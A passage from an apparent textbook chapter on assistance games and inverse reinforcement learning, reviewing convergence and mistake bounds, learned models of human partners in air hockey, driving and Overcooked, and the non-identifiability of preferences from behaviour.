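1. Thompson sampling also becomes optimal in the limit. Since both players have a grain of truth, an existing theorem implies that the probability that each is within ε of its best response converges to 1. But the robot's response is best only according to its own estimate of the reward.
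2. The human is optimal in the limit, so she cannot keep falling short. By teachability, the robot's estimates must therefore converge to the true values.
3. Once the estimates are nearly right, the policy that looks best to the robot is nearly the best one. For example, if every estimate is within 0.1 of the true value, the policy that looks best is at most 0.2 worse than the one that is best.

The pair therefore converges to an ε-equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy, and ε can be arbitrarily small.

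This proof relies heavily on teachability, which requires that the human has an informative action, that the robot draws the right conclusion from it and changes its behaviour, and that both have enough time to benefit. The assumption also applies to policies the robot never tries. The robot that ignores the two buttons violates it, because a teacher who wants tea has no way to correct the robot. The assumption therefore excludes one of the failures that a convergence proof would ideally show to be avoidable.

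Optimality in the limit is also a strong assumption. A robot might be useful because it can work out things that a person cannot, so its learning should not depend on the teacher becoming a perfect decision-maker. The assumption is more plausible if a highly capable AI system is helping her. But even if both assumptions hold, the robot has no extra incentive to investigate what she wants, and the pair may still settle on tidying the shelves.

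### Counting the teacher's surprises

A limit on the number of mistakes may be more useful to a teacher than a guarantee about equilibrium. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) proves such a limit for a robot that carries out many tasks for the same person. In each task, the total reward is θ + R. The robot knows R, which is specific to the task, but not θ, which stays the same. In the paper's parking example, R rewards a car for getting into the space, and θ covers general good driving, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

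The robot proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's expected reward is within ε of the best possible, the teacher does nothing. Otherwise she is surprised and shows the robot an optimal policy.

Suppose θ is a single number between −1 and 1 that measures how much the teacher likes noise. Its true value is −0.8, and ε is 0.1. In each task, the robot can use a loud method worth θ + R or a quiet one worth 0. It chooses as if θ were the midpoint of the range it has not yet ruled out.

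At first the midpoint is 0. With R = 0.3, the loud method looks worth 0.3, so the robot chooses it. Its true value is −0.5, so the teacher objects and shows the quiet method. The robot discards the upper half of the range, which leaves −1 to 0, with a midpoint of −0.5. In the next task, R is 0.3 again, and the robot correctly chooses the quiet method. In the third task, R is 0.6. The loud method now looks worth 0.1 but is really worth −0.2, so the robot chooses it, surprises the teacher again, and keeps only the range from −1 to −0.5.

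The midpoint is now −0.75, which is 0.05 from the true value. The robot's choices can therefore be at most 0.05 worse than the best ones, and it will never surprise her again, even though all it knows for certain is that θ lies between −1 and −0.5. For any other θ between −1 and 1 and any sequence of such tasks, the robot would surprise her at most four times, because four halvings bring the midpoint within 0.0625 of the true value.

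With d unknown weights, the range becomes a region in d dimensions. The robot encloses the remaining candidates in an ellipsoid and acts on its centre, c. Let x be the average features of the robot's policy and x\* those of the teacher's, so that a policy's value is (θ + R)·x. When she is surprised, her policy is better than the robot's by more than ε under the true θ. Under c, the robot's policy looked at least as good as hers. Subtracting one comparison from the other removes R and gives

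(θ − c)·(x\* − x) > ε

The true θ therefore lies on a known side of a plane through the centre. The robot discards the other half and fits the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. Each surprise shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of at least exp(1/(2(d + 1))). But the robot never discards a candidate whose weights are all within ε/2 of the true ones, so the volume cannot shrink forever. Comparing the first volume with the smallest possible one gives

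number of surprises ≤ 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

This limit is O(d² log(d/ε)), meaning it grows no faster than a constant times that expression. With ten weights and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the limit is 1,064 surprises. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises it only to 1,571. The limit does not depend on the number of policies or tasks, and it holds even if an opponent chooses the tasks to cause as many mistakes as possible.

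Amin and colleagues also prove that, up to a constant factor, no algorithm can guarantee fewer than d × log(1/ε) surprises. An opponent can ask about one weight at a time and choose R so that the robot has an even chance of being wrong. Each round of d questions then produces about d/2 surprises and halves the uncertainty about each weight. This leaves a gap between d and d², so a better algorithm may exist.

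### Avoiding mistakes and knowing the reward

If the same task keeps repeating, the robot can copy the first demonstration and never surprise the teacher again. It then learns almost nothing more about θ, so identifying θ requires suitable tasks. Amin and colleagues prove that a robot free to design its own tasks can identify θ to within an error of ε from only O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations, however many states there are.

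The robot creates an environment with one reference state, whose reward counts as zero. From every other state, the teacher can either stay forever or go to the reference state for good. She stays in state s if θ(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative, where θ(s) is the state's unknown reward and R(s) is the reward the robot adds. Because the robot chooses R(s), it can halve the range of possible values for every θ(s) with each demonstration. If every θ(s) is known to lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find them all to within 0.01.

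The known task rewards R remove the ambiguity about the scale of θ, which ordinary IRL cannot do. Doubling θ changes how it compares with R, and so affects behaviour. Two candidates for θ lead to the same optimal policies in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. Designing tasks that distinguish the other candidates requires great control over the teacher's surroundings, as does the single-response theorem of Kleine Büning and colleagues. If the environment is fixed and the robot can vary only R, it can learn about a feature only if different policies lead to different amounts of that feature.

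Showing a complete policy after every surprise is also a lot of work. In a more realistic version, the robot acts, and the teacher objects when an action is more than ε worse than the best one. She then takes over from the state where the robot went wrong. If she started from the beginning, she might never reach that state, and her demonstration would not address the mistake. Because chance affects each demonstration, the robot collects a batch of them before updating its estimate. The limit on surprises then grows to roughly d²/ε², ignoring logarithms.

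These bounds assume that the teacher notices every mistake larger than ε and responds with an optimal demonstration. Amin and colleagues suggest that a flaw she doesn't notice may not count as a mistake. That is reasonable for small differences in taste but less so for harm that she discovers later. The bounds also limit only the number of mistakes, not when they happen or how bad each one is, so the robot could make its last mistake after years of good behaviour.

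### Learning a shared code over many rounds

In Repeated IRL, the teacher's general preferences never change, and she corrects the robot by demonstrating. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study an assistance game in which the teacher's wishes can differ from round to round. In each round, she sees her current θ and takes an action, and the assistant responds without seeing θ. Both then see the reward, which is between 0 and 1. In most earlier assistance games, the robot never saw the reward.

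For example, the teacher might want a different breakfast each morning and press one of several buttons, and the assistant brings something. The pair has to learn both what the buttons should mean and which breakfasts are worth having a button for. The researchers measure success by assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward the pair earned)

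The algorithms use α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. If the best pair of policies would have earned 0.9 per round, regret per round converging to zero guarantees an average of only about 0.57, though the actual average may be higher.

The number of possible policy pairs grows very quickly. Ten wishes, five buttons and ten responses give 5¹⁰ × 10⁵ pairs, almost a trillion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the search by treating the assistant's policy as a menu with one response for each button, from which the teacher picks the best item for her current wish. A new item adds less value to a full menu than to an empty one. If tea is worth 1 to her and coffee 0.5, adding tea to an empty menu adds 1, but adding it to a menu with coffee adds only 0.5. This property, called submodularity, allows an efficient algorithm to optimise over fractional menus and then round the result to a real one, keeping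 at least a 1 − 1/e share of the value on average.

As described so far, this algorithm chooses both players' policies. To split the work, the teacher runs it on her past wishes and follows the policy it gives her. The assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each button, which tries different responses and favours those that have earned more reward. Whenever the teacher's algorithm changes the policies, the assistant has to relearn some of what the buttons mean, so the teacher's policy should change rarely and the assistant should adapt quickly.

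The teacher's algorithm changes policies about √T times in T rounds. The assistant's loss from adapting to these changes grows as √(T × number of changes), which is √(T × √T) = T^(3/4). Total regret therefore grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the game. The bound on regret per round shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

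A code agreed in advance improves the rate to T^(1/2), so halving the bound takes only four times as many rounds. When the policies change, the teacher presses a secret random sequence of buttons and then spells out the assistant's new policy. In a game of 10,000 rounds with ten buttons and ten responses, the secret sequence takes eight presses and the policy another ten, so the teacher gives up 18 rounds to save the assistant from learning by trial and error. In general, no algorithm can improve on T^(1/2) by more than logarithmic factors.

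### Limits on efficiency and on changing wishes

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share larger than 1 − 1/e in every game unless RP = NP. If RP equalled NP, fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof uses the known hard problem of choosing k sets that together cover as many items as possible. Choosing the best menu is the same problem when there are k buttons and each response satisfies a certain set of wishes. The result concerns the worst case as games grow. A small game with three wishes, two buttons and three responses has only 72 policy pairs, so a computer can check them all.

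The positive results also require the sequence of wishes to be fixed before the game starts. If an opponent could choose each wish after seeing how the pair has played, the pair could keep losing reward forever compared with the best fixed pair of policies. Suppose there are N wishes but only N − 1 buttons, and a response earns 1 only if it matches the wish. In every round, at least one wish has at most an even chance of success, and the opponent picks it. A fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, could have satisfied at least (N − 1)/N of the wishes. With three wishes, the loss is therefore at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 per round.

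That comparison uses the full benchmark. If the benchmark is reduced to 1 − 1/e of its value, the same calculation shows a loss only when there are five or more wishes. The comparison also assumes a worst-case opponent. A person who tires of coffee after having it three days in a row may be much easier to serve, but the guarantees do not cover her because her wishes depend on what the assistant has done.

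The demands on the teacher are a greater obstacle. The assistant can use any learning algorithm that adapts quickly enough, but the teacher has to follow the prescribed one. She would need to record her past wishes, work out what each policy would have earned, solve an optimisation problem and round the answer with the same random numbers every time. Her algorithm also ignores how the assistant responds. A real teacher would probably notice that the blue button now brings toast and start using it for toast.

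Because the assistant sees the reward, which many tasks do not allow, it can learn directly which response to each button earns the most and never has to infer θ. The theorem therefore establishes how well the pair will do in this game, but does not guarantee that the assistant will know what she wants in another. It also does not cover long tasks in which one action affects later states, since each round is separate.

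### When the two players have different rewards

Mao and colleagues drop the assumption that the learner and the expert share a reward. Their algorithm, BISIRL, has two parameter lists, θ_l for the learner and θ_e for the expert, and uses them to compute a policy for each player. It alternates between two nested problems:

1. In the inner problem, the learner keeps θ_l fixed, interacts with the expert and adjusts θ_e to make the expert's recorded behaviour as likely as possible. A small penalty discourages large parameters.
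2. In the outer problem, the learner adjusts θ_l so that the resulting policies earn more of its true reward.

It may seem odd to estimate θ_l when the learner can already see its own rewards. Mao and colleagues do so because they want both policies to come from a single game, which θ_l and θ_e define together. Changing θ_l also changes how the learner behaves, and therefore what it infers about the expert. The outer step has to include this indirect effect:

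total slope = direct effect of θ_l − (mixed curvature) × (inner curvature)⁻¹ × effect of θ_e

The two curvatures measure how the slope of the inner problem changes with each list of parameters. Calculating them exactly takes time proportional to the square of the interaction's length. BISIRL instead estimates them by moving all the parameters slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and comparing the results. This takes time proportional to the length.

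The convergence theorem states that after K outer steps,

average expected squared slope ≤ constant / √K

A hundred times as many steps therefore makes the bound ten times smaller. But the theorem bounds the slope, not the distance from the best policy. For example, a car's policy of always waiting at a crossing could be a stationary point if setting off slightly earlier would risk a collision, even if driving round behind the pedestrian would be much better. The theorem also does not show that the learner has identified the expert's reward.

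The proof requires reward models with four continuous derivatives and an inner problem that is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Mao and colleagues assume that the likelihood part of the inner problem is convex, so adding the penalty makes the whole strongly convex. The convexity assumption is plausible for rewards that are weighted sums of features, but generally fails for neural networks.

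Two details weaken the proof further. BISIRL keeps its parameters within a fixed region, but the proof assumes they never reach the edge, where the slope need not be zero even at the best point. The formulas for the players' policies also add the two rewards together, as though one planner controlled both players. In a purely competitive game the sum is zero, so the formulas would give random behaviour. It is therefore unclear how far the theorem applies to players whose goals conflict.

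### The crossing experiment

The experiments do not depend on these details of the proof. In one, a robot and a simulated human crossed paths on the way to different destinations, and each lost reward for a collision. Mao and colleagues compared BISIRL with four other methods, running each ten times. Higher numbers (closer to zero) are better.

| Method | Robot's reward | Human's reward |
|---|---|---|
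| Both rewards known | −20.22 | −12.98 |
| Inference from demonstrations by both players | −20.63 | −13.52 |
| BISIRL | −21.09 | −13.16 |
| Cooperative method, which assumes a shared reward | −54.20 | −38.09 |
| Ordinary IRL, which ignores the players' influence on each other | −101.45 | −41.40 |

With BISIRL, the robot's reward was within about 4% of what it earned when both reward functions were known, while assuming a shared reward made it do much worse. Collisions rose at first because both players headed for their goals more directly, then fell as the learned policies began to avoid them. In a StarCraft II battle where the two players did share a reward, the cooperative method scored 18.94 and BISIRL 18.87, so assuming a shared reward did no harm in that case.

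In each test, the researchers computed both players' policies from the learned reward functions, so the robot faced a human who behaved as it had learned to predict. These scores therefore do not show how well the robot would do with the original human, who might be harder to avoid than predicted.

The table compares what each of these results assumes and guarantees.

| Setting | Assumption about the human | What the robot receives | Guarantee |
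|---|---|---|---|
| General game with private observations | Becomes optimal and can always gain by correcting the robot | Its own observations, without the reward | Convergence to an ε-equilibrium, which may be a bad one |
| Amin and colleagues, tasks in any order | Notices every loss above ε and demonstrates optimally | Demonstrations after surprises | O(d² log(d/ε)) surprises |
| Amin and colleagues, robot designs the tasks | Demonstrates optimally in every task | A full demonstration of each task | Reward identified to within ε after O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations |
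| Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, repeated game | Follows the prescribed algorithm, with wishes that do not react to play | Her action and the reward in each round | Average reward approaches at least 63% of the best joint policy's; regret grows as T^(3/4), or T^(1/2) with a shared code |
| Mao and colleagues, unequal rewards | Pursues a fixed reward that fits a smooth model, with a convex inner problem | Complete interactions and its own reward | Average squared slope shrinks as 1/√K, if the parameters stay inside the permitted region |

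## Inferring rewards compared with implicit models of human strategy

In the crossing experiment, Mao and colleagues' robot estimated the human's reward function and used it to predict how she would move. A robot could instead learn to predict her movements directly from recordings of people at crossings. It would then have an implicit model, which predicts or encodes a person's strategy without explicitly representing what she wants.

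The simplest implicit model comes from behaviour cloning, in which a neural network learns from recordings how likely a person is to take each action in each situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of learning to turn right at a particular junction because the expert did. Inverse reinforcement learning would instead look for a reward function that explains the turn.

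In most of the experiments below, the robot knows its own reward or receives it as it acts, for example when it blocks a puck or serves a soup. It has to work out what the other person will do, but not what she values. The results therefore show how well robots coordinate with people, which is only part of what a robot in an assistance game has to do.

### Encoding a strategy in a few numbers

Suppose a robot is defending its goal in air hockey, and the striker always aims away from where the robot last blocked. To prepare for the next shot, the robot only needs to predict its general direction, such as "left", "middle" or "right". It doesn't need to infer the striker's reward function.

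Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, developed a method called LILI for repeated encounters like this. They assume that the other player has a latent strategy z, which stays the same during an encounter and may change before the next one. The new z depends on the old one and on what happened in between. The robot sees neither z nor the rule that changes it, and records only its own states, actions and rewards. It learns in four steps:

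1. A neural network called the encoder turns the record of the last encounter into eight numbers, which serve as a prediction of z for the next encounter.
2. A second network, the decoder, takes these numbers together with the robot's state and action at each moment, and predicts the robot's next state and reward.
3. The training algorithm compares these predictions with what happened and adjusts both networks to make the observed states and rewards more likely. The decoder has no other information about the other player, so the eight numbers have to capture whatever matters about the strategy.
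4. The robot learns by reinforcement learning which action to take, given its state and the predicted z.

Nobody tells the robot what the eight numbers mean, and none of them need correspond to "left" or "right".

The robot maximises its reward over many encounters, so it can gain by steering the other player towards a convenient strategy. In one simulation, the robot had to reach a hidden target on a circle. The target moved one step clockwise if the robot finished the last encounter inside the circle, and one step anticlockwise if it finished outside. A version of LILI that considered only the current encounter followed the target accurately. The full version alternated between finishing inside and outside, which kept the target near the robot's starting point.

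Xie and colleagues then had two robot arms play air hockey, one as the striker and one as the defender. A defender that moved at random blocked 18% of shots. One that used ordinary reinforcement learning, without encoding the striker's strategy, learned to guard half the table and blocked 44%, while LILI blocked 91%. When the researchers added a bonus for blocks on the left, LILI also drew 41% of the striker's shots to that side, compared with about a third for the version that ignored its influence on the striker.

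The evidence from play against a person is much weaker. One expert practised for ten minutes and then took 40 shots at each of two defenders, using the same rule as the robot striker. The defender trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked 18 shots, and the one trained with LILI without influence blocked 29. The researchers had wanted to test the full version of LILI, but it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle and failed when a human's shots were imperfect.

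### People who adapt in different ways

LILI assumes that everyone changes strategy by the same rule. But one striker may aim away from the last block while another ignores it, so the same encounter can lead to different shots. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) extends the method, as RILI, to cover such differences. RILI adds a second encoder, which takes the strategies from the last four encounters and summarises the rule that seems to connect them. Another network combines this summary with the latest encounter to predict the next strategy and estimate how uncertain the prediction is. The robot's policy uses all of this, so the robot can act cautiously when the prediction is uncertain.

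In simulations, the other player's rule changed at random about once every 100 encounters. RILI earned nearly as much as a robot that was told the other player's strategy, while LILI did little better than one that ignored it. After meeting about 300 rules, RILI could still play well against the first five. When the researchers introduced new rules that people had suggested in an online survey, RILI's performance dropped but recovered within 1,000 encounters.

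Parekh and Losey also ran two studies with people. In the first, 22 participants played a computer game of tag, hiding on a circle while the robot tried to guess their position. Each method started with no experience and played 15,000 rounds in total, or about 680 per person. RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI. Towards the end, people playing against RILI also hid more often in the half of the circle nearer to the robot's starting point, which suggests that the robot had learned to influence them.

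In each round of the second study, one of 11 participants and a Fetch robot arm each chose one of five coloured blocks. The robot earned more reward the closer its hand finished to the person's block, but it never saw which block that was. Both methods practised for 10,000 rounds with simulated people, then played 30 rounds with each participant. RILI matched the person's block more often than LILI for 10 of the 11 participants. LILI chose the middle block 87% of the time. This is a safe choice for a robot that cannot predict the person, because no other block is very far away.

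The researchers had asked these participants to choose a pattern and stick to it. The study therefore shows that RILI can adapt to different people within 30 rounds, but not that it can keep up with someone who changes her pattern.

RILI also comes with a bound on how well it will do with new people drawn from the same population. If costs lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

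average cost with new people ≤ average cost with N earlier people + √((K + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N))

K measures how much the robot's encodings of strategies and rules differ from a standard bell curve. Even if K is 0 and δ is 0.05, the square root is 0.26 for 40 people, and about 330 people are needed to bring it down to 0.1. The derivation also seems to have a gap, because K covers only the encodings, but the training algorithm also fits the networks to the same N people. Networks overfitted to those people could do badly with new ones without increasing K. In simulations, however, the cost with new partners stayed below the bound.

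### Merging in front of another driver

LILI and RILI were tested only against other methods without an explicit model. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches directly in simulated driving. The robot's car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, and a human driver is coming up from behind in the middle or left lane. The robot does best if it moves into the left lane in front of her, because she will slow down to make room, and waiting for her to pass would lose time.

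The researchers tested three kinds of learner:

- **Explicit.** The robot assumes that the driver maximises a weighted sum of known features. She wants to make progress, and to avoid other cars, lane edges, sudden manoeuvres and leaving the road. The robot infers the weights by IRL, predicts how she would respond to each of its possible plans, and picks the best plan.
- **Black-box.** The robot plans in the same way, but a neural network predicts the driver's response from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan.
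- **Model-free.** The robot learns a driving policy by trial and error, without predicting the driver at all.

The explicit and black-box learners first trained on recordings of the human driving alone. The researchers then gave them further data of different kinds.

| Learner | Further data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The driver near a car at constant speed | Merged in front of her |
| Black-box | The same | Let her pass |
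| Black-box | The robot's own drives | Let her pass |
| Black-box | Its own drives, plus drives by a robot with a perfect model of her | Reached about the same reward as the explicit learner, with roughly ten times as much data |
| Model-free | Several orders of magnitude more of its own drives | Never came close |

The explicit learner merged in front of the driver even before it received any further data. At that point, its predictions of her driving were much like the black-box learner's, but they depended more on the robot's plan. The explicit model included a feature for avoiding other cars, so it predicted that she would slow down if the robot moved in front of her. The black-box learner's neural network had no data on her reacting to other cars, so its predictions hardly changed with the robot's plan.

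Data from a car at constant speed did not help the black-box learner enough, because that car affected the driver only mildly. Data from the learner's own drives did not help either. It expected the driver not to make room, so it never tried to merge in front of her and never saw her make room. The robot in the earlier example with two doors was stuck for a similar reason. The black-box learner improved only when the researchers added drives by a robot that already knew how she would respond. Even then, according to one caption in the paper, it let her pass on average.

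This comparison favours the explicit learner because the driver was a program that maximised exactly the features the learner assumed, in the way it assumed. The explicit learner might also have failed if its initial training had given no weight to avoiding cars. The model-free learner was at a further disadvantage because it was not given information about how the cars move and could not plan ahead.

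### When the explicit model is wrong

Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver in eight ways without changing the explicit learner's assumptions. One version had blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, and one panicked and stopped when another car came close behind. At first, the explicit learner did better than the black-box learner in every case they report. The black-box learner caught up in most cases but never surpassed the explicit learner, even with data from ideal drives.

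But this was partly luck. One version of the driver was aggressive and tried to stay in front of the robot. The explicit learner wrongly predicted that she would slow down, so it merged in front of her. Merging was a mistake over the short distance the robot planned ahead, but it earned more reward than waiting over the whole drive. A more accurate prediction would have made the robot wait and earn less. The result depends on the reward function the researchers chose, and it is hard to recommend a car that cuts in because it wrongly expects the other driver to brake.

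They also tested whether models trained on the original driver would work with the altered ones. The explicit model generally transferred better. It kept attempting to merge, which became easier because several of the changes slowed the driver. The neural network's predictions got worse in these unfamiliar situations.

The researchers caution that their results come from simulated drivers and a single task, which they designed so that the robot's influence on the driver would matter. In an earlier version, where the robot came up behind the driver and tried to get her to move aside, almost any prediction led to the right plan. They expect that a black-box learner with enough suitable data would usually outperform an explicit one with wrong assumptions.

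A wrong explicit model does not always help. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applied standard IRL to simulated people who attend to only part of their surroundings. Even with the rewards, discount factor and amount of noise fitted, the best model behaved much more erratically than the simulated people and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

### Learning to cook with strangers

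Much of the research on implicit models uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. In the usual research version, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both get the same reward for each soup, so the robot knows the goal and only has to adapt to its partner.

A robot could learn the game by playing with copies of itself, as programs have done for chess and Go. In a competitive game, a mistake by the human only helps the robot, but in a cooperative game the robot may rely on her to do something only its copies would do. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They used half the recordings to clone a partner for the robot to practise with, and the other half to clone a partner to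 test it with.

Robots that practised with the cloned partner did much better with the test partner than robots trained with copies of themselves. With real people, the advantage was smaller but still appeared in most kitchens. The clones were crude and sometimes got stuck walking into each other until the researchers made them take a random step. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that people divided up the cooking and serving in ways that cloned players never did.

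A robot can also prepare to work with people without using recordings of them. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 programs separately, each with copies of itself, and saved each one at the start, middle and end of its training. They then trained a robot to cooperate with all 96 saved versions. The separately trained programs had developed different habits, and the early versions behaved like beginners.

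The robot and a cloned human served an average of 10.6 soups per game when the robot had practised with both beginners and fully trained partners, but only 4.7 when it had practised with fully trained partners alone. In a study with 114 people, the robot that had practised with both scored higher than one that had practised with a cloned human, and people preferred playing with it.

These robots trained in the same kitchens where the researchers tested them. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varies both the partners and the kitchens during training. Its robot, CECP, also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's action. In 100 new kitchens, robots trained in a single kitchen failed, and CECP did better than a robot trained in many kitchens but only with copies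 of itself.

The researchers then had 73 people play with CECP and five other robots in two kitchens. CECP had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the others had, but CECP still scored significantly higher than all five. People also found it the most adaptable and least frustrating.

### Recognising a partner's strategy during a game

A robot that has practised with many partners still has to work out which kind it is playing with now. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* with a method called TALENTS. A neural network learns to encode a partner's recent play in a form that predicts the partner's next actions. The method then groups similar encodings into K strategies, and the robot practises responding to each one.

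During a game, the robot gives each strategy a weight and updates it after every action its partner takes:

1. Multiply each weight by P(action | strategy)^η, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Replace each weight w with (1 − α)w + α/K.

If η = 1, the first step is Bayes' rule. The second step keeps every strategy's weight above a minimum in case the partner switches. Suppose there are two strategies, "cook" and "serve", and the partner has taken ten actions that were each four times as likely under "cook". Bayes' rule alone now gives odds of about a million to one in favor of "cook". If the partner switches to serving, the robot must see more than ten actions before it favors "serve". With α = 0.05, the weight of "serve" never falls below 0.025, and three actions are enough.

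This rule, called fixed share, has a bound on regret. According to Li and colleagues, a robot that meets a new strategy will do no worse than if it responded to the closest strategy it knows. But the rule scores each strategy by how well it predicts the partner's actions. In the driving experiment, better predictions did not always lead to more reward, so a bound on prediction errors does not by itself guarantee a good score in the game.

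In tests with simulated partners, TALENTS scored 431 on average, compared with 323 for another method that generates practice partners and 195 for a robot trained on a population without modelling strategies. In one kitchen the order was reversed, with TALENTS scoring 28 and the others 41 and 70 respectively. The researchers suggest that the strict division of labour in that kitchen left little room to adapt. They also had 119 people play one round with each robot, and teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the others.

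### Which actions were mistakes

In air hockey, the defender has to block a shot to the left whether or not it was deliberate. But a robot that is trying to help someone needs to know which of her actions she would want it to support.

Suppose that when the teacher makes her morning coffee, she reaches for the sugar 88% of the time and for the salt, which is in a similar jar, 12% of the time. An implicit model can predict both accurately, but the robot can't work out from the prediction alone whether to pass her the salt or put it out of reach. An explicit model with β = 1 explains the same percentages by giving sugar a reward 2 higher than salt, since 1/(1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88. Under this model, reaching for the salt is a mistake, so the robot puts the salt out of reach.

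But the explicit model's answer depends on its assumptions as well as the percentages. If the second jar contained cinnamon, which she enjoys about once a week, the percentages could be the same, and the model would still classify choosing cinnamon as a mistake. Reversing the sign of β and of both values also leaves the percentages unchanged, but the model would then describe someone who wants salt and usually fails to get it.

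More of her behaviour can help. If she pours the salty coffee away and makes another cup, a reward for drinkable coffee explains both why she usually reaches for sugar and why she starts again after using salt. An implicit model could learn that she pours the coffee away after adding salt, but nothing in the model would identify one action as correcting the other. For similar reasons, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, recommends behaviour cloning for predicting choices in familiar conditions but not for judging whether a change would leave people better off.

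*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows what a helper can do with explicit rewards. From recordings of uncooperative cooks in Overcooked, the researchers estimated what each cook wanted and then built an AI partner that maximised

the first cook's own reward + λ × the second cook's own reward

A designer can make the AI partner more helpful than anyone in the recordings by raising λ, but only if the method separates the two rewards correctly. With one of the tested methods, raising λ did not help the other cook and sometimes made things worse.

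### Hybrids

Swamy and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches, so that assumptions about people guide the robot when it has little data, and a more flexible model is used as it collects more. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) do something similar in *Optimal Behavior Prior*. They train a neural network to play Overcooked well in many kitchens, then train it further on recordings of people. The first stage builds in the assumption that people are trying to do the task well, so the network only has to learn from the recordings how they fall short.

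The test used a simulated human and recordings from 40 kitchens, half of them for training. A network trained only on the recordings never completed a soup, while one that had first learned to play well scored much closer to the simulated human. Yet the two networks predicted the human's actions about equally well. The human waited on about 55% of steps, so the first network could achieve a low prediction error mostly by assigning a high probability to waiting. A designer who compared only the prediction errors would have missed the difference in the networks' ability to cook.

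The researchers then trained a robot with each of these models as its partner. Practising with the improved model gave the best results in almost every kitchen, though sometimes by a small margin. Practising with the ordinary clone gave worse results than assuming that the human played perfectly. Laidlaw and colleagues' most useful models of Minecraft builders also combined imitation with planning towards a goal.

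Another kind of hybrid uses rewards only to create practice partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* gives simulated cooks different preferences, such as a reward of −5, 0 or 5 for picking up an onion. The robot learns to cooperate with the cooks' different habits. Li and colleagues included similar partners in their training population. In both cases, designers must guess which preferences people might have.

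### New goals, guarantees and inspection

As in the example of the moved coffee machine, a reward function can still be useful in new surroundings where a copied policy fails. CECP shows that an implicit model can also handle new surroundings if it has trained in enough different ones, but this requires a fast simulator. The goal also stayed the same throughout CECP's training. If the guests wanted salad, a robot trained to make soup in thousands of kitchens would not learn from that training that the goal had changed.

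The available proofs differ too. Besides the results on convergence, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives provably efficient algorithms that carry observed behaviour over to new environments by estimating a kind of average of the reward functions that fit the demonstrations. Its proofs, like most about IRL, assume that the robot knows how the person's reward leads to her behaviour. The bounds for RILI and fixed share do not need a reward function for the human, but they do not guarantee that the robot will learn what she wants.

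A person can read an explicit model more easily, at least when it is a short list of weights. If the robot gives a large negative weight to tiles beside the laptop, the teacher can see this and correct it. A neural network reward function is much harder to read. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns against treating its raw numbers as measures of how much people value things, and asks researchers to report which differences between rewards the data can establish.

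Implicit models can also be partly interpreted. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues trained robots in Overcooked with partners who were fast at some jobs and slow at others. The robots had a memory but no component for modelling partners, and were rewarded only for soup. Using probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a chosen property from a network's internal activity, the researchers could recover the partner's speed at each job from the robot's memory. The probes worked much less well when the robot had no control over which job its partner did, and so had less use for the information. Zhang and colleagues similarly found signs of the partner's skill in CECP's internal activity.

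To train such a probe, researchers need partners whose speed or skill they already know. They could train a probe for a person's goals in the same way, but only with people whose goals they already knew, and those goals are what a robot using IRL is meant to infer.

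## Wrong models of the teacher and robots that influence their own lessons

A robot can infer a reward function only if it has some model of how the teacher's goals lead to her actions. If that model is wrong, more observations may make the robot more confident in a wrong answer. Another risk is that the robot can influence the teacher's actions, and therefore what it learns about her goals.

### Goals and mistakes that explain the same behaviour

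*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer sees at most the resulting policy, p(R).

Suppose the teacher eats a biscuit every afternoon, and the robot knows what she would do in every possible situation. Each row of this table fits all of her behaviour perfectly.

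| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants everything she does |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to avoid everything she does |
| Produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | She has no preferences |
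| Pursues her goals, but gives in to snacks when tired | Puts health above biscuits | The biscuit is a lapse |
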